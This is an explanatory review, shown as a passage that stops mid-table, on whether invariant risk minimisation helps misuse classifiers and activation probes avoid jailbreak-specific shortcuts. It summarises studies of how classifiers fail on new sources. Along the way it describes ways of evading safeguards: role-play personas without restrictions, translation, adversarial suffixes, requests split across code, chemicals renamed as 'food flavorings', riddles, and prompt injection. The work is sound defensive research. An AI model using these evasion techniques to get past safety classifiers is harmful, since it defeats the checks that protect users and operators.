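# Invariant risk minimisation for misuse classifiers: does it reduce jailbreak-specific shortcuts?

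## Misuse classifiers, jailbreaks and shortcuts

A misuse classifier is a model that labels a prompt, or a whole exchange between a user and an AI system, as harmful or benign, so that the system can block harmful ones. Companies that offer large language models use these classifiers as a second line of defence, because models trained to refuse harmful requests do not do so reliably. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get past these defences. A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests in the same general way, for example by setting them inside a role-play, translating them into Zulu, or adding a string of odd characters found by automated search.

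The harmful examples used to train misuse classifiers come largely from past attacks. A classifier can therefore learn cues specific to one collection of prompts or one style of jailbreak, and fail on the next. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that penalises reliance on cues whose relation to the label changes between data sources. It may reduce this problem, depending on what the cues are, which data sources developers have, and what attackers do next.

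### Where a classifier sits, and how it errs

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. Some attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. Others got past the output classifier by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic then tried an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and the answer together as the model produces the answer. Human testers found serious vulnerabilities in it about half as often per query as in the separate classifiers.

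A misuse classifier can also be a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it needs about 20,000 times less per token than a separate classifier with four billion parameters. Their production system runs a probe on every exchange and passes roughly the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. Google has also deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

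Wherever it is placed, a classifier usually gives each text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system intervenes. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *CT0* (2026) reports this trade-off for its fast detector on one test set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 benign lookalikes. At one threshold, the detector caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 14 of the benign ones (6.7%). At a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% and flagged 34 (16.2%).

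Those false positive rates would be far too high for a public chatbot, because harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 prompts contain 100 harmful ones, and a false positive rate of 5% adds roughly 5,000 false alarms. Operators aim for much lower rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in *WildChat* (2024), a public log of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a formula that treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

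Researchers often prefer to summarise a classifier's performance with the AUC (area under the curve), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing training methods, but a classifier with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a particular threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors that use a model's internals against twelve jailbreak families. On Llama 3, one detector had an AUC of 0.918 for a family that adds adversarial suffixes, but it caught 0.2% of those prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign ones. On Llama 2, the same detector's scores for that family were bunched just below the threshold, so raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased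 the share of attacks it caught from 11.4% to 100%.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. When the researchers set this detector to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. A training method could therefore raise AUC without catching more attacks at a threshold the operator can tolerate, so AUC alone doesn't show whether the method helps in practice.

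### Where the training prompts come from

Developers train misuse classifiers on prompts from many sources, where a source is any dataset, red-team campaign or attack method that supplies training prompts. Papers on IRM call a source an environment, and other papers call it a domain. Some sources contain undisguised harmful requests. Red-team campaigns supply attempts by people whom a developer has asked to break a model. Automated attacks supply machine-made jailbreaks, for instance by having one language model rewrite a request repeatedly until another complies. Chat logs supply benign prompts for comparison, but real chats also contain jailbreaks. Many of the jailbreaks in *WildChat* are exact copies of prompts circulating online, so a classifier can detect many of them by memorising a few popular templates.

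The mix of sources matters because the proportion of harmful prompts differs between them. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full counts for an open classifier with about 87,000 training examples. Among its stand-alone prompts, 77% of the machine-written direct requests are harmful, compared with 50% of the machine-written jailbreak-style prompts and 22% of the prompts that human annotators took from older datasets. Any feature that reveals a prompt's source therefore helps predict its label.

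In some datasets, a prompt's source completely determines its label. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) took its 3,900 jailbreaks from two collections of jailbreak prompts and its 19,650 benign queries from WildChat. A classifier that only recognises WildChat's style would therefore label every benign query correctly.

Sources also differ in how they label data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, combined machine-written prompts about finance, medicine and law with real chats, jailbreaks from the wild and older human-written data. Three language models voted on the labels of the specialist prompts, while the real chats were labelled by OpenAI's moderation tool. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses labels from a language-model judge and excludes passages that the judge left unlabelled from both training and testing. Two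 sources can therefore give the same sentence different labels because they used different labellers, even if the users meant the same thing.

### Shortcuts and stable features

In an invented example, a classifier is trained on two sources. Source A, a red-team campaign, contains 1,000 role-play prompts, of which 900 hide a harmful request. Source B, a chat log from a storytelling site, contains 200 role-play prompts, of which 10 are harmful. Pooled training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error over the combined data. Of the 1,200 role-play prompts in that data, 910 (76%) are harmful, so the classifier lowers its average error by treating role-play as a sign of harm. On another storytelling site, it will block novelists. It may also allow a harmful request made without role-play.

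Role-play here is a shortcut: a cue that predicts the label in the training sources but not in new ones. A stable feature is one whose relation to the label is the same in every source considered. Suppose that 99% of prompts asking for working instructions to make a nerve agent are harmful in source A, and 99% in source B. In symbols,

P(harmful | feature, source A) = P(harmful | feature, source B).

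The equation holds for the nerve-agent request. It fails for role-play, where the two sides are 0.90 and 0.05.

The stability test covers only the sources considered, so its result depends on which sources are chosen. If a second red-team campaign in which 90% of role-play prompts are harmful replaced the storytelling site, role-play would pass the test, even though novelists would still use it in the same way.

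Shortcuts such as the role-play cue help a classifier only because the stable feature is hard to detect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives the example of a betting write-up and an anti-gambling warning, which share almost all of their wording but differ in intent. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which accepts any rule that separates the two classes in the training data and does not require the classifier to account for the rest of the text. In their illustration, the phrase "credit card details" dominates the decisions of several classifiers, and moving it elsewhere in the prompt can flip the decision. Similarly, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters raised false alarms over words such as "bomb" in historical or medical discussions.

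In real data, role-play can indicate a jailbreak, but it also appears in harmless prompts. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) cites an earlier detector that beat general moderation tools by using cues such as role-play framing, which correlated strongly with jailbreak intent. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) includes harmless role-play prompts to check for false alarms. Their pattern reads much like a jailbreak, casting the model as a college admissions officer whose family faces "severe consequences" if a diversity report fails. Several of the harmful prompts that the classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) missed were inside long fictional narratives, which seem to have diluted the signs of harm. None of these papers gives a general rate at which role-play is harmful, and the rate surely depends on the data source.

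### Harmful request or attack technique?

Whether role-play counts as a shortcut depends on what the label means. Many studies mix two labels, "this request is harmful" and "this prompt uses an attack technique". They come apart easily:

| Prompt | Harmful request? | Attack technique? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request for nerve-agent instructions | Yes | No |
| The same request, put to a chemist in a play to get past the model's refusal | Yes | Yes |
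| A request for a limerick after a text telling the model to ignore its rules | No | Yes |
| A scene for a fantasy game | No | No |

Role-play is a shortcut for the label "harmful request", since the harm lies in what the user asks for. It may be legitimate evidence for the label "attack technique", because the technique is to present the request as a character's words, but it is only partial evidence, as the fantasy game shows. Piet and colleagues draw the same distinction within a single prompt, which they split into an exploit (the text that fools the model) and a payload (the harmful instruction).

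How well a classifier detects toxic prompts is a poor guide to how well it detects jailbreaks. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts to a public chatbot and found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. Their model trained on six older toxicity datasets caught 37.2% of the toxic prompts but only 5.1% of the jailbreaks. A model trained on just one of the six, ToxiGen, caught 61.3% of the toxic prompts and 80.0% of the jailbreaks. *CourtGuard* (2026) warns that merging ToxicChat's two labels into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict creates systematic disagreement, especially where the chatbot refused the jailbreak.

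Merged labels are still common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) groups harmful requests, jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack under the word "malicious". In that benchmark LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of the harmful requests and 28.9% of the jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2, also from Meta, caught 36.7% of the harmful requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks. LlamaGuard's 28.9% is hard to interpret. The jailbreaks may have successfully disguised harmful requests, or some of the prompts may have contained an attack technique but no harmful request, in which case a harm classifier was right to let them pass.

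*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes harmful intent from harmful content that appears in the conversation. A company may want to log harmful intent even when the model refuses.

Mixing labelling criteria seriously affects IRM. If one source labels by harm and another by technique, the relation between role-play and the label differs between them, so IRM will penalise reliance on role-play as a cue. This is appropriate for a harm classifier but may be wrong for a jailbreak detector.

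Data collection can reduce the same shortcut more directly. Rao and colleagues include both harmful and benign prompts, with and without a jailbreak style. Their stand-alone jailbreak-style prompts comprise 11,289 harmful and 11,411 benign examples, so within that group the style predicts almost nothing about harm. The dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) likewise pairs disguised harmful queries with benign queries of similar form. This approach works for the tactics that the dataset covers.

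### A new dataset, a new family, an attacker who adapts

Researchers test whether a classifier generalises using three degrees of novelty, the mildest of which is a new dataset. In a leave-one-source-out test, they train the classifier on every source but one and test it on the one left out. Fomin runs this test on prompt-attack classifiers and finds clearly lower scores than on ordinary test splits. But the left-out dataset may well contain jailbreak families that also appear in the training data.

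A harder test is to withhold a whole jailbreak family from training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for four families of attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so a detector that had only learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would also score close to 100%.

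The hardest attackers to defend against are adaptive ones, who change their prompts in response to what the classifier detects. Tehabsim et al. and Piet et al. both assume attackers who do not adapt, and Fomin states that testing on a dataset left out of training does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers.

The name of Kramár and colleagues' "Adaptive Red Teaming" test set can mislead, because its attacks were not adapted to the probe. A language model rewrote each harmful request once as a story, with no feedback from the probe. (A more elaborate version with feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded did not work significantly better.) Their chosen probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, compared with 2.41% of already published jailbreaks. This is a high failure rate on an unfamiliar disguise, but it doesn't show what a person could do by watching the probe's responses and trying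 again.

Success at one level does not carry over to the next. A classifier that has learned to ignore role-play should make fewer mistakes on a new storytelling site. That does not help with a harmful request in Zulu if the classifier processes Zulu too poorly to detect the stable feature. An attacker who notices that role-play no longer affects the classifier can also disguise the request itself. One example in Cunningham and colleagues disguises a request for hydrochloric acid as a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift".

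## Diagnostic studies: what prompt classifiers learn

A classifier that relies on shortcuts should do well on new prompts from its training sources and worse on prompts from anywhere else. Fomin measured this difference with 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts carried the broad label "malicious", which here also covered attempts to extract a secret password from a model and indirect prompt injections. (An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or some other text that an AI system will process.)

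The main classifier in this study was a linear probe. It takes a language model's activations at the end of the user's message, multiplies each one by a fitted weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Few classifiers are simpler, which makes it easier to find out what this one has learned.

### The drop on an unseen source

Researchers usually test such a probe with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts together, split them into five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four, so each dataset appears in both the training and the test data. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in this test and 0.912 in the leave-one-source-out test. The chance that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

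Three other models showed the same pattern. From cross-validation to a new source, AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. The cross-validation scores are nearly identical, so they don't show that the probes on the two Qwen models will lose about twice as much AUC on a new source as the probe on Gemma.

The loss would matter more to an operator than the AUC suggests. When Fomin set the threshold so that the Llama probe flagged 3% of prompts in unseen benign datasets, the probe caught 55.6% of unseen jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.4%.

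Some of the drop comes from pooling scores across probes, not from shortcuts. The 0.912 is calculated from the pooled scores of 17 probes, each trained without a different dataset (Fomin merged two of the 18, which were near-identical). If one probe scores every prompt lower than the other probes would, the pooled ranking gets worse, even if that probe ranks the prompts in its own test set perfectly. Scores did shift in this way, and the best threshold was 0.01 on two datasets and 0.73 on another. But ranking within a dataset could be poor too. Among the six datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, AUC on the left-out set ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

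Other failures happen because the attack is new to the probe, and even a probe with no shortcuts could fail this way. All of the roughly 10,000 password-extraction prompts belong to the merged dataset, so a probe trained without that dataset has seen no attacks of this kind. Its accuracy on them was 79.4%, compared with 99.5% when the training data included prompts from the same source.

Novelty does not explain every case, though. The Jayavibhav dataset, named after its uploader, contains both jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions, as do several other datasets. Accuracy on Jayavibhav still fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, where guessing would score about 50%. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset of prompt attacks, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

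The gap also does not depend on datasets with only one label, which make up 11 of the 17. It averaged 12.5 points on five mixed datasets, where recognising the dataset is not enough to predict the label. Fomin excluded a sixth mixed dataset because it was 95% malicious. The benign datasets make the overall gap look smaller, because the probe scores close to 100% on some of them whether or not they are left out of training. They also share many exact duplicates with one another, so a left-out benign dataset is not entirely new to the probe.

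Withholding one dataset may leave similar datasets in the training data, so Fomin also ran a leave-one-category-out test, which withholds every dataset of one type at once. The table shows accuracy on the withheld prompts.

| Type of prompt | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
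| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The extra drop in performance is mostly on plain harmful requests. The two datasets of this type, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations, so training on one helps with the other. For jailbreaks, withholding the second dataset made hardly any difference. The two jailbreak datasets may have little in common, since one relies heavily on role-play and the other is multilingual. Or the probe may have already learned whatever it could about jailbreaks from the mixed datasets, which fall outside the four categories but also contain jailbreaks.

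### What the probe relies on

Prompts carry strong traces of their source. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Researchers can look up the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "toxic role-play". (On the raw activations, the dataset classifier was right 89.1% of the time.)

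The 96.6% shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the misuse classifier uses it. For more direct evidence, Fomin examined the misuse probe's weights. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. About 9.2% of the probe's weight lies along the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

The overlap is clear, but even an ideal probe would show some overlap. AdvBench contains requests for help with illegal firearms, while the benign dataset Dolly contains questions such as how hardwood differs from softwood. A direction that separates these two datasets also partly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This may be why none of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

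To find individual shortcuts, Fomin trained a separate probe on the autoencoder features and gave each feature a retention score. Let w be a feature's weight when the probe trains on all the datasets, and let w(−i) be its weight when the probe trains without dataset i. Then

retention = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without dataset A and 0.4 without dataset B. Its retention is at most 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, so most of its weight depends on dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

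Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this definition. Eight of them were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so a simple check of the data would have raised suspicion. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and looked like sound evidence. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the probe was trained without the Jayavibhav dataset. On Gemma-3-27B, 44% of the top 50 features were shortcuts.

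These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. A more basic weakness is that the score flags any feature whose evidence comes mainly from one dataset, whether or not the feature is misleading. A feature that detects requests for a hidden password would lose most of its weight without the password dataset, which accounts for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset. The score can also miss a shortcut that several datasets share, because the shortcut keeps its weight when any one of them is removed.

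Fomin breaks down the probe's score for one role-play jailbreak. The prompt asks the model to play ARIA, an AI from a parallel universe without restrictions, and to explain how to synthesise "energetic materials". The largest contribution, +15.9, comes from a feature for toxic role-play, while the feature for chemicals and explosives adds only +3.2. A feature for non-English or encoded text adds +10.8, although the prompt is in plain English. The probe correctly flags the prompt, but a harmless question put to the same character would presumably activate many of the same features.

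If shortcuts cause the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, and average AUC on the left-out mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features made up for the missing ones.

This result is a problem for the simple idea that a classifier picks up a few bad cues and a better training method removes them, but it doesn't show that shortcuts are harmless. At the same cut-off of 0.5, 43% of the top 200 features are shortcuts, or about 86 features, so removing 14 leaves most of them in place. The result fits a classifier that relies on many weak, overlapping cues at least as well as it fits one that uses no dataset cues.

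Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, stress that a cue can correlate with the label in a dataset without the classifier using it. One way to test whether the classifier uses a cue is to edit the text. In their method, a language model proposes surface patterns, and statistical tests keep the ones that predict the label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the meaning. If the classifier's output shifts, it was relying on the pattern.

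One study trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested whether they relied on ten patterns that predicted the label. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The same method found no such reliance in classifiers of positive and negative reviews, and training against the suspected patterns didn't help. None of these classifiers dealt with misuse, but the same caution applies to prompt classifiers, because a list of suspicious correlations in a set of prompts doesn't show which ones a classifier has learned.

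### Removing the harm but keeping the sentence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset at a time. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as malicious.

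Next, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions using different sentence patterns, and most of the false alarms disappeared. For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged fell from 79.4% to 4.0%. The content was harmless both times, so the sentence pattern must have strongly affected the probe's output.

The harmless versions are imperfect controls because some are so close to the harmful prompts that a person skimming them might also hesitate. GPT-4o was instructed to use words that look or sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money". A probe that classifies every unfamiliar sentence as benign would also produce the recovery seen after rephrasing. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would test this explanation by showing whether the probe still classifies them as harmful.

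Single words also affect what probes flag. XSTest is a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate when trained on the same pairs of datasets, and usually above 95%. Wording alone is therefore nearly enough to tell the datasets apart, so a probe could score very well without representing harm. This doesn't show that the probe relies on wording, since two classifiers can agree on easy data for different reasons.

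The most striking results come from datasets the probes had not seen in training. Wang and colleagues trained probes with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the benign set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious set. These probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions gave especially odd results. The table shows the share of prompts they flagged in one benign dataset and two harmful ones.

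| Model | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

On four of the seven models, the probe flagged benign Dolly prompts more often than prompts from either harmful dataset. These probes did worse than chance, although a probe that detects harm even weakly should do better.

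Grammar is a likely explanation. The malicious training prompts were questions, while the benign ones were instructions, so a probe could separate the two by learning that questions are harmful and commands are not. Such a probe would let through most of AdvBench, which consists largely of commands ("Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally"), and would flag the many innocent questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that probes respond to the form of an instruction.

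Whichever cue the probe learned, the training set-up made a shortcut likely. With one malicious dataset and one benign dataset, any consistent difference between the two predicts the label perfectly. The experiment shows how badly a probe can fail when its training data are this narrow. Developers who combine many sources should expect better results.

Fomin's results suggest how much training on more datasets helps. The Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on 16 datasets other than AdvBench, caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts, while the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained for the same model caught 15.2% and 41.7%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different classifiers and read the activations at slightly different points. The extra datasets help most when one of them resembles the test set. When Fomin withheld both AdvBench and HarmBench from training, the probe caught only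 44.6% of their prompts.

The underlying models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench. This is encouraging for methods such as IRM because it suggests that there is a stable feature for training to find. But asking the question changes what the model computes, so the activations at the end of an ordinary prompt may not contain the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

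Larger classifiers are not immune to surface changes. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025)

 evaluated 15 guard models, most of them easy to evade with typos, ciphers and similar changes, and the same evaluation found that a single adversarial token deceived them 44.5% of the time on average.

### Why some detectors transfer almost perfectly

Other studies report detectors that work nearly as well on unseen attack families as on familiar ones. For example, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that its detector of attempts to extract hidden instructions caught almost every attack from the families withheld from training.

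That detector does not classify single prompts. It links each query to the most similar earlier one and classifies the shape of the resulting network. All four attack families in the test work by trying many variations of a query, so they all produce large clusters of similar queries. A withheld family is new in its wording but not in the one respect that the detector measures. When the researchers used only the system's prompt classifier, on attacks mixed into ordinary conversations, it caught 69%. (It caught at least 95% in a separate test with other collections of extraction prompts.)

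Repetition is a good feature for catching attackers who need many tries. But the result is weak evidence of whether a classifier that reads one prompt at a time will recognise a new disguise.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, report even cleaner transfer for injected instructions. They trained a separate probe on each of six templates for inserting an instruction into a text, then tested each probe on all six. AUC was 1.000 for every pair. Each test kept the task and the developer's instructions fixed, so little changed except the wording of the injection.

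The test also seems to have been easy. Attention Tracker, an earlier method that measures how far a model's attention moves from the user's instruction to the rest of the text, also had an AUC of 1.000 on all six models in Qin and colleagues' main detection test. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried the same method on harder data. Its average AUC was 0.97 on a dataset of short, single-message injections and 0.57 on AgentDojo, where an AI agent does banking or office tasks and the injections sit inside long outputs from its tools. The 0.57 is imprecise because they had only 51 AgentDojo examples, but it is far below 1.000.

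Similar families and easy benign data therefore both seem to inflate the good results, and there is some evidence for each separately. Fomin's figures for plain harmful requests show the effect of similar families. With the same probe and benign datasets, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the related dataset was also removed from training. The evidence on benign data comes from the system-prompt study, which mixed the same four attack families into three sets of ordinary conversations. The detector flagged 0.10% of the benign queries in one set and 3.40% in the more varied *WildChat*.

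Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on three datasets and tested them on three unseen mixes of prompts, one of which deliberately pairs injection attacks with harmless prompts that use attack-like wording. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a classifier based on word frequencies remained competitive on that mix. A detector's lead on easy benign prompts may therefore disappear on harder ones. The attacks also differed between the mixes, so the benign prompts may not fully explain the result.

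Better benign data may not be enough to make a probe transfer. For one of their four datasets, Kawasaki and Lee had a language model rewrite each attack email without the injection, so an email's topic could not reveal its label. A probe trained on raw activations from this dataset had an AUC of 0.99 on new emails from the same dataset, but between 0.54 and 0.59 on the other three. The rewriting may have left traces of its own for the probe to learn. Across all twelve pairs in which the training and test datasets differed, this kind of probe averaged 0.58, barely better than guessing.

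A classifier that was given only how each of the model's attention heads divided its attention between the instruction and the other text did much better, with an average of 0.79. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that these features contain less information about the particular words in a text, so the classifier has fewer chances to overfit. An experiment with a more flexible classifier supports this. Using a small Qwen model and AgentDojo as the training data, they let the classifier take account of correlations between heads. AUC on AgentDojo itself rose from 0.883 to 0.917, while AUC on another set of agent tasks fell from 0.836 to 0.411.

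Even the attention features are not stable across sources. In the short injections and the emails, attacks reduce attention to the user's instruction in nearly every head of that Qwen model. In AgentDojo, attacks increase it in 41.7% of the heads, although the small sample makes about a quarter of all the directions unreliable. A detector that has learned the usual direction will therefore treat some signs of an attack in AgentDojo as signs of safety. In these heads, the relation between attention and the label reverses from one source to another, which is the kind of change that IRM penalises.

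## How invariant training works

Pooled training shuffles the prompts from every source together. This discards the record of which source each prompt came from, which could expose a shortcut. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that researchers, not nature, shuffle the data. Their method, IRM, keeps the sources separate during training and looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every source.

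### Invariant causal prediction

The idea behind invariant training comes from an older statistical method called invariant causal prediction. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this method to identify which measured variables directly cause an outcome. It relies on the fact that a rule predicting the outcome from all its direct causes keeps working when other things change, provided nothing interferes with the outcome itself, whereas a rule based on the outcome's side effects may fail.

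In the linear version, the rule is

Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ + εᵉ.

Here e is a setting, such as one experiment, Y is the outcome, and X is the list of measured variables. The constant μ and the weights γ are the same in every setting, and γ is zero for any variable the rule doesn't use. The error ε must have the same distribution in every setting and be independent of the variables the rule uses. X may change in any way between settings.

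The method tests, for every subset of the variables, whether a rule using only that subset stays the same across settings. It then keeps the variables that appear in every subset that passed. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty subset failed. Once the researchers accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only YPL273W passed. If the settings are all identical, the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes.

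Testing every subset of variables does not work for prompts. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so 20 variables give more than a million, and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. It would also be odd to call any single activation value a cause of harm. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection about the pixels of an image. IRM therefore has to learn suitable features as well as check that they are stable.

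### The IRM objective

IRM splits a classifier into two parts. The first, Φ, turns a prompt into features, and the second, w, turns the features into a verdict. Training solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every source e, w minimises Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v.

Rₑ is the average loss in source e, and Σₑ sums this over the training sources. w∘Φ means computing the features with Φ, then applying the classifier w.

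IRM solves a problem with two levels. The inner level finds the best classifier for each source, given a choice of features. The outer level considers only features for which one classifier is best in every source, and picks those with the lowest total loss. For the usual loss functions, the learned features must therefore be stable in the sense defined earlier, meaning that a given feature value carries the same chance of harm in every source where it occurs. The constraint does not restrict feature values that occur in only one source, which causes problems with some attack data.

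Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because every change to Φ requires finding the best classifier for each source again. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered measuring how far w is from each source's best classifier. This fails because a shortcut with a tiny coefficient in Φ can still have a large effect if w gives it a huge weight. As the coefficient shrinks towards zero, the best w grows without bound, and the distance jumps when the coefficient reaches zero, which is the value training is supposed to reach.

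### IRMv1: a penalty for each source

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ now produces the final score, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies every score. The slope measures how the loss in source e would change if all the scores were scaled up slightly. If the slope is negative, scaling the scores up would reduce the loss in that source, and if it is positive, scaling them down would. Squaring the slope penalises both cases. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. With λ = 0 and sources of equal size, IRMv1 is the same as pooled training.

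The method is easy to apply to a probe. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) keep a small language model frozen and train only a linear layer on top, so pooled training and IRMv1 adjust the same weights and differ only in the training loss. At each step, the program computes the loss and its slope separately for each source, adds up the penalised losses and updates the layer.

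The slope test is weaker than the original constraint because it checks only whether scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss on each source. A classifier can pass if its overconfidence on some prompts cancels out its underconfidence on others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which the strict form of IRMv1 relies on a shortcut more than pooled training does.

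### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two cues: whether the prompt uses role-play framing and whether it names something dangerous. Half the prompts in each source are harmful. A cue "agrees with the label" when it is present in a harmful prompt or absent from a benign one. In this example, naming something dangerous is the stable cue.

| | Role-play framing | Stable cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in source A | 90% | 75% |
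| Agreement in source B | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement in a new source | 10% | 75% |
| Best weight in source A | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Best weight in source B | 1.39 | 1.10 |

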